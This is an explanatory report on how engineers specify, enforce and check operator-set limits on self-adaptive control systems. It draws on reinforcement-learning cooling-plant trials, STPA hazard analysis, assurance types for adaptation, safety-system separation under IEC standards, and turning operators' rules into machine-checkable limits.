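# Human-set limits on autonomous systems that adapt while running: specifying, enforcing and checking them

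## Systems that adapt while running, and the limits people set on them

A runtime-adapting system, which researchers usually call a "self-adaptive system", changes its own settings, configuration or learned model while it is operating. Examples include a cooling plant that resets its own water temperatures every few minutes and a delivery robot that switches to a different way of finding the edge of the pavement when the weather worsens. Adaptation is distinct from autonomy. Diemert and Weber (2022) observe in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* that a robot with one fixed configuration can find its own way around a city without being adaptive, while an adaptive thermostat has only modest autonomy.

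The idea developed in corporate computing, where IBM warned in 2001 that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to install, tune and maintain. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) described an alternative in which machines manage themselves according to goals an administrator gives them. Industry has since adopted the idea. For *Self-Adaptation in Industry*, Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022) surveyed 184 practitioners in 21 countries, and they give as a typical use a cloud service that adds or drops computing capacity as demand changes. They recruited participants through their own contacts, so the survey is a better guide to how firms use adaptation than to how many do.

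In a power network or a vehicle, a bad change of this kind can injure someone, so people set operator limits, which are restrictions the system must stay within whatever it learns or selects. To place a limit well, an engineer must first know which part of the system makes the changes.

### The part that does the work and the part that changes it

Engineers divide a system that adapts while running into two parts. The managed system does the job the owner wants done. The managing system monitors the managed system and its surroundings, and reconfigures the managed system to serve a set of goals. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) uses a drone as its example. The aircraft that flies the mission is the managed system, and the software that replans its missions is the managing system.

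The managing system repeats four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) that share a store of knowledge, hence the abbreviation MAPE-K. On the drone, it monitors the battery, analyses the charge and detects that it is too low, plans an early landing, and executes the plan.

A building's cooling plant shows the loop in more detail. Chillers cool water, pumps circulate it, and cooling towers release the heat outside. Controllers on the equipment work towards target values, or setpoints, such as a chilled-water temperature. In most plants, a rule-based program called the Sequence of Operations chooses the setpoints and turns machines on and off. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) used a learning program to make those choices at two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. In MAPE-K terms,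 which the paper does not use, the equipment and its controllers are the managed system, and the learning program is the managing system.

Every five minutes, the program reads 50 values, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. Engineers chose these from 176 available measurements. If a reading is missing, the program can fill a short gap with an earlier one.

In the textbook version, the analysis step first checks whether the system is meeting its goals and generates new options only if it is not. The cooling program runs a full search every cycle regardless, generating about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the fixed limits on commands. Ten neural networks, trained separately on the same data, then predict each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 later measurements. The program discards any combination that looks likely to push one of those measurements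 over a limit, and requires a wider margin where the networks disagree.

To plan, the program chooses among the remaining options. It usually takes the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks. About one time in twenty, it tries a promising but less certain option because it needs varied data to learn from. It executes the choice by sending the settings to the building management system, which runs its own safety checks and can alter a command before the equipment receives it. The shared knowledge consists of the trained networks, the record of past readings, and a configuration file that lists the sensors, the permitted actions, the objective and the limits. The program must have each decision ready within a minute.

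In three-month trials at two sites, the program used about 9% and 13% less energy than the rule-based controllers, which engineers had tuned beforehand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes these trials as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. That seems right, since they ran in mild seasons with the developers on hand to fix data faults and conflicting limits.

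Some designs combine the two parts in one piece of software. The ground vehicle in *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) runs all four steps inside its ordinary control cycle, because a separate manager would be too slow on cheap hardware. This makes the design less modular. A separate manager lets engineers develop and verify the adaptation logic by itself, and gives them an interface for inspecting a change before it takes effect. The loop also does not prescribe a technique for carrying out the steps. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews attempts to use language models and other generative AI in all four.

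### Three kinds of change

Researchers usually classify adaptations by what they change. *Composing adaptive software* (McKinley, Sadjadi and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes tuning a program's variables from exchanging whole algorithms or components. *A Survey on Engineering Approaches for Self-Adaptive Systems (Extended Version)* (Krupitzer, Breitbach and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with servers. A rule that switches on more of the servers already configured changes only a parameter, while adding a new server to take over from a faulty one changes the structure.

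For setting limits, it is more useful to classify changes by where the new behaviour comes from and how much of it anyone could have examined in advance. This gives three kinds of change, and the cooling plant makes all three.

The first is tuning a parameter. At one site, the program could set each chiller's water temperature anywhere from 40 to 52°F (about 4 to 11°C), in fixed steps. People can write down such a range and study its highest and lowest values. Combinations are more difficult, because a value that is harmless alone may cause harm when combined with eleven other values.

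The second kind of adaptation is switching between prepared configurations. Some plants can run their chillers' compressors or, when the outside air is cold enough, leave them off and cool the water passively. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, describes small drones with three prepared responses to trouble: stabilise and finish the flight, loiter, or land on the spot. Engineers can test each configuration before deployment, but the system may still use one in the wrong conditions. Diemert and Weber imagine a water heater with ten prepared controller settings. One of these, an aggressive setting meant for fast-flowing water below 2°C, has not been shown to be safe with warm, slow water.

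The third kind is learning a new model from operating data. Once a day the cooling program retrains its networks on all the data collected so far. The permitted range for a chiller setpoint stays the same, but the rule that picks a value within it changes. Here the learning changes the managing system. Learning can also change the managed system directly. In another version of Diemert and Weber's heater, a neural network controls the heating element, and the managing system rewrites that network. There are far too many possible networks for anyone to list and check each one beforehand.

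When a product changes only through software releases, engineers finish and test each version, and someone approves and installs it. Its inputs vary from hour to hour, but its rules stay the same until the next release, and every copy of a version has the same rules. By contrast, two copies of a learning program that start out identical in different buildings will have different rules within weeks. A learning program's changes also take effect immediately unless people require approval of updates. Installations often change in both ways. During the cooling trials, engineers several times revised the software that passed the program's commands to the equipment, so the learning program had to adapt to their releases as well as to the weather.

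### Goals, limits, actions and the people involved

A goal is what the system should achieve, a limit is what it must respect while doing so, and an action is a particular thing it does. In the cooling plant, the goal is to use as little energy as possible. One limit is that the main supply water must be no warmer than 45°F. Setting the first chiller to 44°F is an action. The program may choose between ways of saving energy, but it may not save energy by letting the supply water get warmer than 45°F.

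An action limit applies to the command itself, so software can check it before sending the command. An outcome limit applies to a later measurement, which software can only predict when it chooses the command. The supply-water limit is an outcome limit. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not guarantee such limits would be met, and they tolerated small violations.

People remain responsible for both goals and limits. Kephart and Chess warned in 2003 that self-management would reduce the number of human errors but greatly magnify the effect of any mistake in the goals, and that such a mistake would be hard to trace because its effects are indirect. A mistake in the objective affects every choice the program makes afterwards, whereas a technician's typing error might affect only one setpoint.

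Besides writing the goals, people can take part while the system runs. With goal-level guidance, they set objectives, priorities and limits, and the system chooses the actions. With action approval, a person must accept an action before the system takes it. A human-in-the-loop system waits for a person's input before it proceeds. A human-on-the-loop system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Authors use these terms somewhat differently, so anyone reading a supplier's claim of "human oversight" should find out whether the system waits for a person's input.

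In the cooling trials, people approved the handover of control to the learning program but only supervised what it did afterwards. An operator had to flip a switch before the program could take control. It then sent new settings every five minutes without anyone approving each one. Staff could withdraw control whenever they were uncomfortable, and the software withdrew it automatically if a measurement went too far past a limit or if no permitted action remained. Either way, someone had to flip the switch again before the program could resume control.

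*Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (2022) reports that practitioners tend to want people on the loop, supervising the system, because people who were constantly involved would become a bottleneck. In *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment*, Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues (2024) describe how people supervising drones often act on stale information, because data take time to reach the screen and people take time to think. A person who intervenes may also fail to overcome the system. In *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) cite the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which an automatic system acting on a false reading of the aircraft's angle to the airflow pushed the nose down while the pilots fought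 to raise it.

### Hazards and safe states

Safety engineers distinguish hazards from accidents. An accident is an unplanned event that causes a loss, such as an injury or damage to property. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to an accident under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. In Diemert and Weber's water heater, the hazard is water flowing out at above 90°C for more than two seconds, even if it touches nobody. The distinction helps engineers set limits because they can control the water's temperature but not who uses it.

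A safe state is a condition the system can reach and hold without unacceptable risk. The heater can reach one easily. An independent monitor measures the outflow and, if the water gets too hot, closes a valve and cuts the power. This is harder for other machines. A car stopped in a traffic lane is not yet safe and may have to get off the road first, and a drone in the air cannot simply cut its motors. In the cooling trials, control went back to the Sequence of Operations and the plant kept running. That old program served as the fallback controller, the simpler controller that takes over when a limit is at risk. A fallback controller is also a basic part of runtime assurance.

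Hazards appear in the managed system because it is the part that interacts with the world, but their causes may lie elsewhere. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, give the example of a vehicle whose adaptive function wrongly adjusts the electronic brake controller, making the brakes weaker than conditions demand even though every part of the brake may be working. They found that existing hazard analysis methods for these systems covered causes in the managed system but omitted those in the managing system. This is a serious omission because managing systems are typically complex software and can fail too.

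### Why yesterday's tests may not describe today's behaviour

Test results for a product with fixed rules remain evidence of its behaviour until the next release, provided conditions stay within those the tests covered. A system that adapts while running can change its behaviour after testing, so its test results can become outdated even when the system has no fault.

In the cooling trials, for example, the sensor inside a chiller sometimes read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, which was used for the 45°F limit. The program learned to compensate by setting the chiller to 47°F, which produced 45°F water in the pipe and saved energy while respecting the limit. If a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same command would produce 47°F water, and might keep doing so until new data corrected the model. The program would still have passed a test the week before.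 Sensors at these plants did drift, and staff recalibrated them. Chillers also lose performance over months as scale and dirt build up, and regain it at once when someone cleans them.

Old data can also mislead in a way that the usual measure of error doesn't detect. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records from the old controller, the Sequence of Operations, which had issued many of the same commands throughout. Networks trained on those records scored well on that measure without using the commands at all. They had learned how the plant behaved under the old controller, which didn't help them predict what a new command would do.

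Limiting a system to a fixed list of changes does not guarantee that it will keep meeting its goals, because the effects of those changes can vary. Engineers call the set of all changes a system may make to itself its adaptation space. *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2022) studies a campus network of 16 battery-powered sensors whose managing system adjusts transmission power and message routes. Interference and message traffic vary, so the same setting loses more messages in one period than in another. Eventually, no available setting may satisfy the original goals, and the system then has to fall back on a fail-safe strategy. A learned model makes this harder to handle, because its training data contain no examples of situations that have not yet arisen.

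More testing before deployment helps only up to a point, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. But people can set limits in advance for any future model and keep checking them. The first steps are to decide what the system may change, write limits that a machine can check, choose which decisions people will keep, and test whether people can make those decisions. The remaining work is to enforce the limits during operation, verify them before the system enters service, make the safety case, and approve later changes while checking that the limits still hold.

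## Deciding what the system may change

Before anyone can write a limit, people have to decide which changes the system may make to itself, known as its adaptation space. Engineers start from the harm and trace it back to the settings, rather than starting from the supplier's manual. The manual lists every setting the software can reach, but a setting that could injure someone looks much the same there as one that adjusts the display.

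For each kind of change, the result is what Diemert and Weber call an adaptation model, which consists of the parameters the system may change and the constraints on them. A constraint can link parameters, for example by requiring one to stay above a certain value whenever another does. Such constraints rule out dangerous combinations that a separate range for each parameter would allow.

### From losses to settings

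A common method for this tracing is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed. Older methods, such as fault trees, are mostly used to find parts that could break. STPA treats safety as a control problem, so it also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. This suits adaptive systems, because a managing system can pick the wrong setting without being faulty.

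Diemert and Weber extended STPA to adaptive systems in 2023 and tried it on their imaginary water heater, among other examples. The operator sets a target temperature for the water flowing through the heater. A feedback controller drives the heating element, and three numbers called gains determine how strongly the controller reacts when the water is too cold or too hot. The managing system changes the gains so that the outflow reaches a newly raised target within 60 seconds.

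**Losses.** The analysis begins with what people want to avoid. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable, from injury to a failed mission. For the heater, the obvious loss is a scald, but the building's owner might add a lack of hot water. The list needs both, because a heater that never heats would pass the analysis if scalds were the only loss.

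**Hazards.** The analyst then lists the states of the whole system that could lead to those losses. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components at this stage, because recording a cause such as "thermostat failure" as the hazard makes other causes easy to overlook. They also advise against the word "unsafe", which leaves the dangerous condition undefined, and against listing more than about seven to ten hazards. The heater has one hazard, an overheated outflow. The analyst restates each hazard as a constraint, in this case that the outflow must never stay above 90°C for more than two seconds. Engineers later have to reword this plain-English constraint so that a machine can check it.

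**Control structure.** The analyst next draws who or what controls what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. Each controller has a process model, an internal picture of what it controls, which may be wrong. An ordinary heater needs only a controller above a heating element. The adaptive heater has a managing system above the controller, and above that the people or software that set its goals. The drawing also includes the managing system's connections to the equipment, for taking readings and making changes. These can reach further than the controller. In some designs, the managing system can alter a sensor's sensitivity or switch an actuator off. Each such connection needs an entry in the adaptation space.

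**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst asks whether each command in the drawing could cause a hazard if the controller gave it, failed to give it, gave it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long. The heater's controller might leave the element on when the water is already near 90°C. The managing system might apply aggressive gains when the water is warm and flowing slowly, or leave them in place after the inflow warms up. Diemert and Weber found eight unsafe actions in the heater. In one, the managing system records a change in the inflow too late and so picks gains for conditions that have passed.

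For an adaptive system, the analyst also asks which of the system's own changes could make the ordinary controller act unsafely. The element might stay on too long because the gains are too high, because the managing system has made a sensor less sensitive, or because it has installed a new control program. Any setting identified this way needs either a permitted range or a ban on changing it. Diemert and Weber build this question into the method by having the analyst classify each kind of change by its effect on safety. The class then determines which extra causes the analyst looks for.

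**Scenarios.** Finally, the analyst explains how each unsafe action could come about and what would prevent it. In some scenarios, the system fails to make a needed change. For example, interference cuts off some sensors in a wireless network that reports incidents to security staff. Because the network's goals conflict, the managing system finds no configuration that satisfies them all, so it changes nothing and an incident goes unreported. An adaptation space can therefore be too small as well as too large.

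The analysis of the heater produced 12 scenarios and 15 preventive measures, and the analysis of an underwater vehicle produced 60 scenarios and 50 measures. These lists are not exhaustive, since Diemert and Weber wrote only one or two scenarios for each unsafe action. They also did all the analyses themselves, and did not test whether other analysts would reach the same results or whether the extended method finds more than ordinary STPA. Anyone relying on such a list would benefit from having a second team independently repeat part of the analysis.

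### Four types of change

The classification, from Diemert and Weber's 2022 paper, depends on whether a change affects a safety-critical function and on how much of the safety case engineers can complete before deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The heater can be any of the four types, depending on its design.

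A **Type 0 (non-interference)** change does not affect any safety-critical function. Changes to the heater's gains are Type 0 if an independent monitor shuts the heater down within two seconds of the outflow exceeding 90°C. Engineers must show that the monitor works reliably and that nothing the managing system does can impair it. They make this argument once, and later adaptations do not change it.

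**Type I, static assurance.** Without the monitor, the gains affect safety directly. Suppose the managing system may choose only from ten prepared settings, and engineers have shown by analysis and simulation that each one prevents the hazard in all the conditions the heater is meant for. The safety case is again complete before deployment. It must also show that the managing system cannot apply any other setting and that switching is safe, since water might overheat during a switch between two harmless settings. A continuous range of gains would also qualify if the proof covered all of it. A learning program may choose the setting, because a poor choice can make the heater slow but not dangerous.

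Under **Type II, constrained assurance**, the heater still has ten settings, but each is safe only under stated conditions. The heater starts with a conservative setting that suits a wide range of inflows. The managing system then measures the inflow for an extended period. If the statistics show with high confidence that the water is always fast and below 2°C, the system switches to an aggressive setting and adds the new conditions and the evidence for them to the safety case. Engineers must also show what happens if the water later warms up. In 2022, Diemert and Weber allowed each change only to tighten the conditions, so the heater could never have gone back to its conservative setting. They dropped that rule in 2023, which was sensible because going back is the obvious response to warmer water.

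**Type III, dynamic assurance,** applies when nobody can list the options in advance, as in the version of the heater that runs on a neural network. The managing system tests each candidate network in a set of simulated situations, installs it only if it passes, and adds the results to the safety case. It also tracks how long the outflow is above 85.5°C, which is within 5% of the limit, and resets the controller if that time exceeds a threshold, such as 60 seconds in the past hour. Engineers can argue beforehand only that these checks are suitable, and some doubt about each new network remains.

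The type of a change depends more on the design around the setting than on whether the system uses machine learning. A Type I system can use machine learning to choose among its settings without affecting safety, whereas a Type III system may use it to create the options. Designers can often move a change into an easier type. Diemert and Weber say they would probably give a real heater the independent monitor. Their other versions represent machines in which such a monitor is not feasible or itself adapts. The taxonomy has had little testing. The 2022 paper illustrates it only with the heater, and the systems Diemert and Weber analysed in 2023 were all Type II or III.

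### Keeping trips and interlocks separate

In industrial plants, the independent monitor usually consists of trips and interlocks. A trip detects that a measurement has passed a set point and brings the plant to a safe state. An interlock blocks a command that could create a hazard. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises that both should be sufficiently independent of the control system.

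Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover this equipment: IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 for process plants such as refineries. Under the first edition of IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003), designers could either build the ordinary control system to the safety standard or keep it separate enough that it could not compromise the safety system. Adequate independence meant that neither a failure in the non-safety functions nor programming access to them could cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. The condition on programming access is especially relevant to a managing system, which routinely reprograms the controls. At the second of four integrity levels, the 2003 text also ruled out artificial intelligence and dynamic reconfiguration in safety controllers that plants select on their record in earlier use.

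The edition of IEC 61511-1 now on sale dates from 2016, with an amendment from 2017 (IEC, 2026). Voting on a third edition of IEC 61508-1 closed in November 2026, and the listed changes to its scope include a clarification on artificial intelligence (IEC, 2026).

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) lists five reasons to separate the safety system from the control system. Separation reduces failures that affect both systems at once, leaves people free to change the control system, makes the safety system easier to assess, protects it from unauthorised access, and cuts the amount of analysis. The freedom to change matters most for an adaptive plant. Control systems already change far more often than safety systems, and one that adapts may change every few minutes. If both run in the same controller, each change might stop the trips from working.

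What a plant loses by sharing depends on what it shares:

- **A sensor.** If a shared thermometer reads low, the controller overheats the water and the trip does not react. IEC warned that such a fault creates the need for the safety function and disables it at the same moment, and required an analysis of the risk before allowing a shared device of this kind. The plant also loses a useful check, since staff can no longer compare the control reading with the safety reading.
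- **A processor.** A busy managing system can take computing time from the trip. The 61508 Association notes that safety and control programs may run on the same chip in these designs, which makes independence harder to demonstrate. Certified products of this kind do exist, some with better fault detection.
- **A network or engineering workstation.** An intruder or a careless technician who reaches the control system is closer to the safety system too. The same team may also end up maintaining both, and can repeat a mistake in each.

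An adaptive controller can weaken protection even when the protection runs on separate hardware and the controller never alters it. Suppose a safety trip fails on one demand in 100 and the plant needs it once a year. Multiplying the two gives about one dangerous event per century. If the controller learns to save energy by running closer to the limit, and the plant then needs the trip ten times a year, a dangerous event happens about once a decade, although the trip is as reliable as before. This estimate is optimistic if the controller and the trip share parts, because Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, allows such multiplication only when the protections are fully independent.

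ISO/IEC (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, accounts for this effect. Its example classification permits learning during operation only where segregation prevents the AI from affecting the safety function. AI that changes how often a safety system must act counts as having an indirect impact and may learn only during development. This is stricter than a quick reading of Type 0 suggests. Engineers who put a learning controller behind an independent trip should also show that the controller will not need the trip more often than the trip's designers assumed.

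### The finished table

The analysis ends in a table that operators, engineers and suppliers can all read. For a heater with ten prepared settings and an independent monitor, it could look like this, with illustrative permissions:

| Item | What the managing system may do | Who may alter that permission |
|---|---|---|
| Controller gains | Choose a prepared setting whose conditions hold; the aggressive setting only while inflow is fast and below 2°C | Control and safety engineers together, after repeating the hazard analysis |
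| Requests for data from the controller | Send up to a fixed number per second | Control engineer, after testing the load on the processor |
| Target water temperature | Nothing; the operator sets it | Nobody, without a new hazard analysis |
| Range and calibration of control sensors | Nothing; a technician adjusts them under a recorded work order | Nobody, without a new hazard analysis |
| Monitor's trip point, response time, sensor, valve and power cut-off | Never changeable | Nobody; a safety engineer changes the items themselves, after a safety review |
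| Monitor's bypass | Never changeable | Nobody; a named key holder operates it, with an alarm while it is active |

The monitor would catch an overheating heater, but the conditions on the aggressive setting remain so that it doesn't have to act often. The last two rows of the table should need little new work, because a plant that follows IEC 61511 already has a safety requirements specification. Lundteigen's list of what the specification contains includes trip points, response times, resets, bypasses and every interface with other systems. IEC's 2003 text also called for locks or passwords on bypass switches, and for write protection on smart sensors unless a safety review allowed remote changes. By default, the system should not be allowed to change anything missing from the table.

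### How the analysis goes wrong

Analysts often miss indirect effects. Diemert and Weber describe a managing system that requests measurements so often that the controller runs short of processor time for critical tasks. No setting has changed, so an analyst who considered only settings would miss the problem. In service, the controller may respond late or trips may act more often, even though every setting is within its permitted range. A reviewer can catch the gap earlier by reading the list of unsafe control actions. The analysis is incomplete if they all concern the heater and none concerns the managing system.

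Another problem is a setting that nobody at the plant is responsible for, typically one that came with a supplier's equipment. HSE warns that remote diagnostic links can affect safety functions by altering software or parameters, and that technicians can accidentally change a smart instrument's measuring range during maintenance. These are general warnings, not accounts of particular accidents. Staff can easily check for the problem by exporting the full list of parameters from each device and comparing it with the table. A parameter with no row, a row with no name in the last column, or a value that has changed with no matching work order means someone, or the system itself, can change something no one has analysed. For remote links, HSE suggests deciding whether the supplier may only monitor the plant, may operate it, or may also change its software, and then checking that a fault cannot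 give the supplier more access than that.

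## Writing limits that a machine can check

The permissions table from the hazard analysis still contains conditions that are too vague for software to evaluate. One row lets the water heater use its aggressive setting only while the inflow is "fast and below 2°C". An operator can judge what this means as situations come up, but a program needs to have specified in advance what flow rate counts as "fast", which sensor measures the inflow, how long the water must stay cold before the setting becomes available, and what happens if the sensor stops reporting.

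### From an operator's rule to a test

In the cooling trials, Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager could easily look at a situation and tell whether it broke a rule, but could not list all the rules beforehand. The managers had never needed to state them so exactly. After long discussions with them and with Trane, which supplied the building management system, the team arrived at 59 action limits and 24 outcome limits. Three restrictions from the trials show how an everyday rule (the wording here is illustrative) becomes a test:

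| Everyday rule | Test | When software can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't set a chiller too warm or too cold | Setpoint between 40 and 52°F | Before sending the command |
| Don't keep switching chillers on and off | No chiller turns on and off more than once in two hours | Before sending the command, using the log |
| Keep the supply water cold | Highest reading on the main supply pipe at or below 45°F | Afterwards; beforehand, only on a prediction |

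People find it easier to judge cases than to list rules, so it makes sense to start from past records. An engineer can go through them with the operator, asking which moments were unacceptable and which reading showed it, then write the rule and run it over the whole record. If the rule flags an hour the operator considers normal, it is too tight or lacks a condition. If it passes an hour the operator would have stopped, a rule is missing. This won't find every problem, because the record contains only what the old controller did, and a learning program will try other things.

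Each limit needs a named sensor, a unit, a threshold, a period, the conditions in which it applies, and a response to missing data. The unit is easy to overlook, and Luo and colleagues found sensors that reported in different units from the limits. If an upper limit of 45 is in Fahrenheit and the sensor reports Celsius, supply water at 15°C (59°F) passes the test even though it is 14°F too warm.

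Some limits have thresholds that change. One limit in the trials capped a temperature at a value calculated from six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the facility manager. In outline, the cap varies linearly between two values as another measurement changes, plus 3 degrees of slack, up to a fixed ceiling. For example, if the line runs from 48°F on a 60°F day to 42°F on a 90°F day, and the ceiling is 50°F, then on a 75°F day the line gives 45°F and the slack raises the cap to 48°F. Anyone reviewing such a limit should check who can change its numbers, because changing one can loosen the limit without changing the formula.

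### Limits on commands and limits on results

Software can guarantee that commands stay within an action limit by never generating one outside it. In the cooling program, action limits also made the search manageable, reducing even a coarse grid of settings from about 10 million combinations to about 100,000. The guarantee covers only the command, however, so a permitted command can still produce water that is too warm if the chiller responds slowly or its sensor is wrong.

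Electricity grids have the same division. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains that engineers can easily keep a generator's output between its minimum and maximum by restricting the commands, but that keeping the resulting voltages and line flows within bounds is much harder because the grid responds nonlinearly to commands.

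For each outcome limit, the cooling program applied this test to every candidate command:

predicted mean + k × standard deviation ≤ limit

To check a command against a maximum, the program adds a margin to the mean prediction of the ten neural networks. The margin is the standard deviation, which measures how much the networks disagree, multiplied by a number k that people choose. Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 8°C, and the networks predict a mean of 7.6°C for some command, with a standard deviation of 0.3°C. The command passes if k is 1, because the total is 7.9°C, but fails if k is 2, because the total is 8.2°C. For a minimum, the program subtracts the margin. The trials used a k of 1.

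If the standard deviation described the true prediction error, and errors followed a bell curve, this command would push the water above 8°C about 9% of the time. A command that only just passed would exceed the limit about 16% of the time at a multiple of 1 and about 2% at a multiple of 2. These percentages do not apply to the cooling program, because its standard deviation reflects only disagreement among networks trained on the same data. After a technician recalibrates a sensor, all ten networks may agree on a wrong prediction. Searching for the cheapest of many commands adds to the problem, because warmer water is usually cheaper and the program therefore tends to pick commands whose temperature the networks have underestimated. Engineers can measure the true rate by counting how often the water exceeded the limit after a command had passed, and then adjust k. A larger k also rejects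 more commands, sometimes all of them.

The program applied the limits before deciding whether to experiment, so its occasional trials of less certain commands had to pass the same test. This matters because experimenting freely on a live plant is a bad idea. In *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022) note that engineers have to negotiate how much the program experiments with the people running the facility, who usually want its behaviour to become stable early.

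A prediction also covers only a fixed period, which was 15 minutes in the trials. Turning off a chiller has longer consequences, because the limit on switching may keep it off for two hours. The team therefore used fixed rules, based on expert knowledge and past data, instead of the networks to set the number of running chillers. They did not let the program control the order in which chillers start, because the order's effect on how evenly the chillers share the work appears only over weeks.

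Another approach is to put the limit into the objective as a penalty. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller whose score falls as the air between the server racks warms towards and past a threshold. Before weighting, the penalty is about 0.3 at one degree below the threshold, 0.7 at the threshold and 1.3 at one degree above. Because the penalty rises gradually, a large enough energy saving can outweigh going slightly over the threshold. People therefore have to decide how much energy a degree is worth. Luo and colleagues found such figures very hard to obtain, which is one reason they filtered commands instead.

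Su and colleagues classify limits that rely on penalties as soft, because penalties encourage compliance without guaranteeing it. They also separate limits that must hold at every moment from limits on a total or an average. A limit on an average is easier to satisfy but can allow a dangerous peak. For example, readings of 6, 6, 6 and 12°C average 7.5°C, which meets an average limit of 8°C even though the last reading is 4°C above it. Su and colleagues conclude that most limits in power systems have to hold at every moment.

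### The cooling trials

DeepMind, Google and Trane ran the two trials for three months each, and Luo and colleagues published the results in 2022. The algorithm resembled one that Google had described in 2018 for its own data centres. Commercial buildings were harder to control than data centres because demand changed with the number of people inside and the program had to coordinate several chillers.

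The learning program and the old controller, the Sequence of Operations, ran each plant on alternate days, so both had similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays. The team discarded the first two hours after each handover, when the plant might still be responding to the previous controller. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and by how much cooling the building needed, and compared the two controllers only within the same group. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to the conditions in which the plant had spent more time, to calculate the savings of about 9% and 13%.

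The program retrained daily, but each day added only about 300 examples, and facility managers expected it to match the old controller within a few weeks. Luo and colleagues plot savings over time for one site, where savings grew during the trial. The program may have learned from the extra data, but the team also fixed software faults, and cooler autumn weather made larger savings possible. The trial does not show how much each of these contributed. Savings were smaller when the weather was hot and demand was high, probably because the program has fewer options when equipment is running near capacity.

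Energy savings don't show whether the program stayed within its limits, so Luo and colleagues measured that separately. In one trial, the program met the outcome limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. The old controller also broke some of the stated limits. Luo and colleagues explain that people had set some of these too tightly, and they worked with Trane to correct them. This explanation is plausible for rules that nobody had written down before, but a badly run plant would also break limits that were set correctly. Before loosening a limit, an engineer should find out whether it was too tight or the old controller was running the plant badly.

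Because the trials alternated between controllers, the learning program never ran a plant for more than about a day at a time. Slow harm, such as uneven wear on the chillers, would have been hard to detect and even harder to attribute to one controller.

### Closed-loop control in 2025 and 2026

The trials have ended, and companies now sell software that sends commands to industrial equipment on its own, an arrangement engineers call closed-loop control. Zhan and colleagues ran their controller in a working commercial data centre for a total of 2,000 hours. It adjusted the fans and valves of the air-cooling units, cut cooling energy use by 14 to 21%, and broke no safety or operating limit.

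At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several learned controllers now run the process that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa, which built the controllers, trained them on a simulator of the plant, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that that system's safety functions still applied (Yokogawa, 2025). In early results, the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity. The announcement doesn't include a list of limits or a count of violations, and a buyer should ask for both.

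Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) reports that AI functions became a standard part of the company's CENTUM plant control system in November 2026. Xinhua's *深度智控* (2026) profiles a Chinese firm that sells closed-loop control to data centres and semiconductor plants. The firm's founder says a 2021 data-centre test raised efficiency by 22 to 28%. Researchers have also used learned control on experimental fusion machines, where the hot gas can become unstable within thousandths of a second, too fast for an operator to approve each command. Hale's *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (2026) reports five successful experiments on one machine, with people setting the goals.

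Many of these systems learn before they take control. Zhan and colleagues trained theirs on past records. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes using a simulator because a controller that learned online might let a data centre overheat. The program in the DeepMind, Google and Trane trials instead retrained every day on the plant it was running. Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune* describes a product launched in 2026 for water and wastewater plants as a layer that keeps learning alongside the existing controls.

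There is less published evidence than product announcements suggest. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes this kind of learning as at an early stage in production-scale data centres, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms. In electricity grids, Su and colleagues found that researchers work mostly in simulation and that real-world use is largely confined to lower-risk settings such as building energy systems.

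### Limits that refer to time

A plain threshold can be stricter than the operator intends. Supply water may rise slightly above 8°C for a few minutes when demand jumps, and the operator may not mind as long as it soon comes down. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules of this kind. A rule in this language starts from comparisons such as "temperature at or below 8°C" and combines them using "and", "or", "not", "always" and "eventually", where the last two can have a time window. The rule "at every moment, the water is at or below 8°C at some point in the next 10 minutes" becomes:

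always (eventually within 10 minutes (temperature ≤ 8°C))

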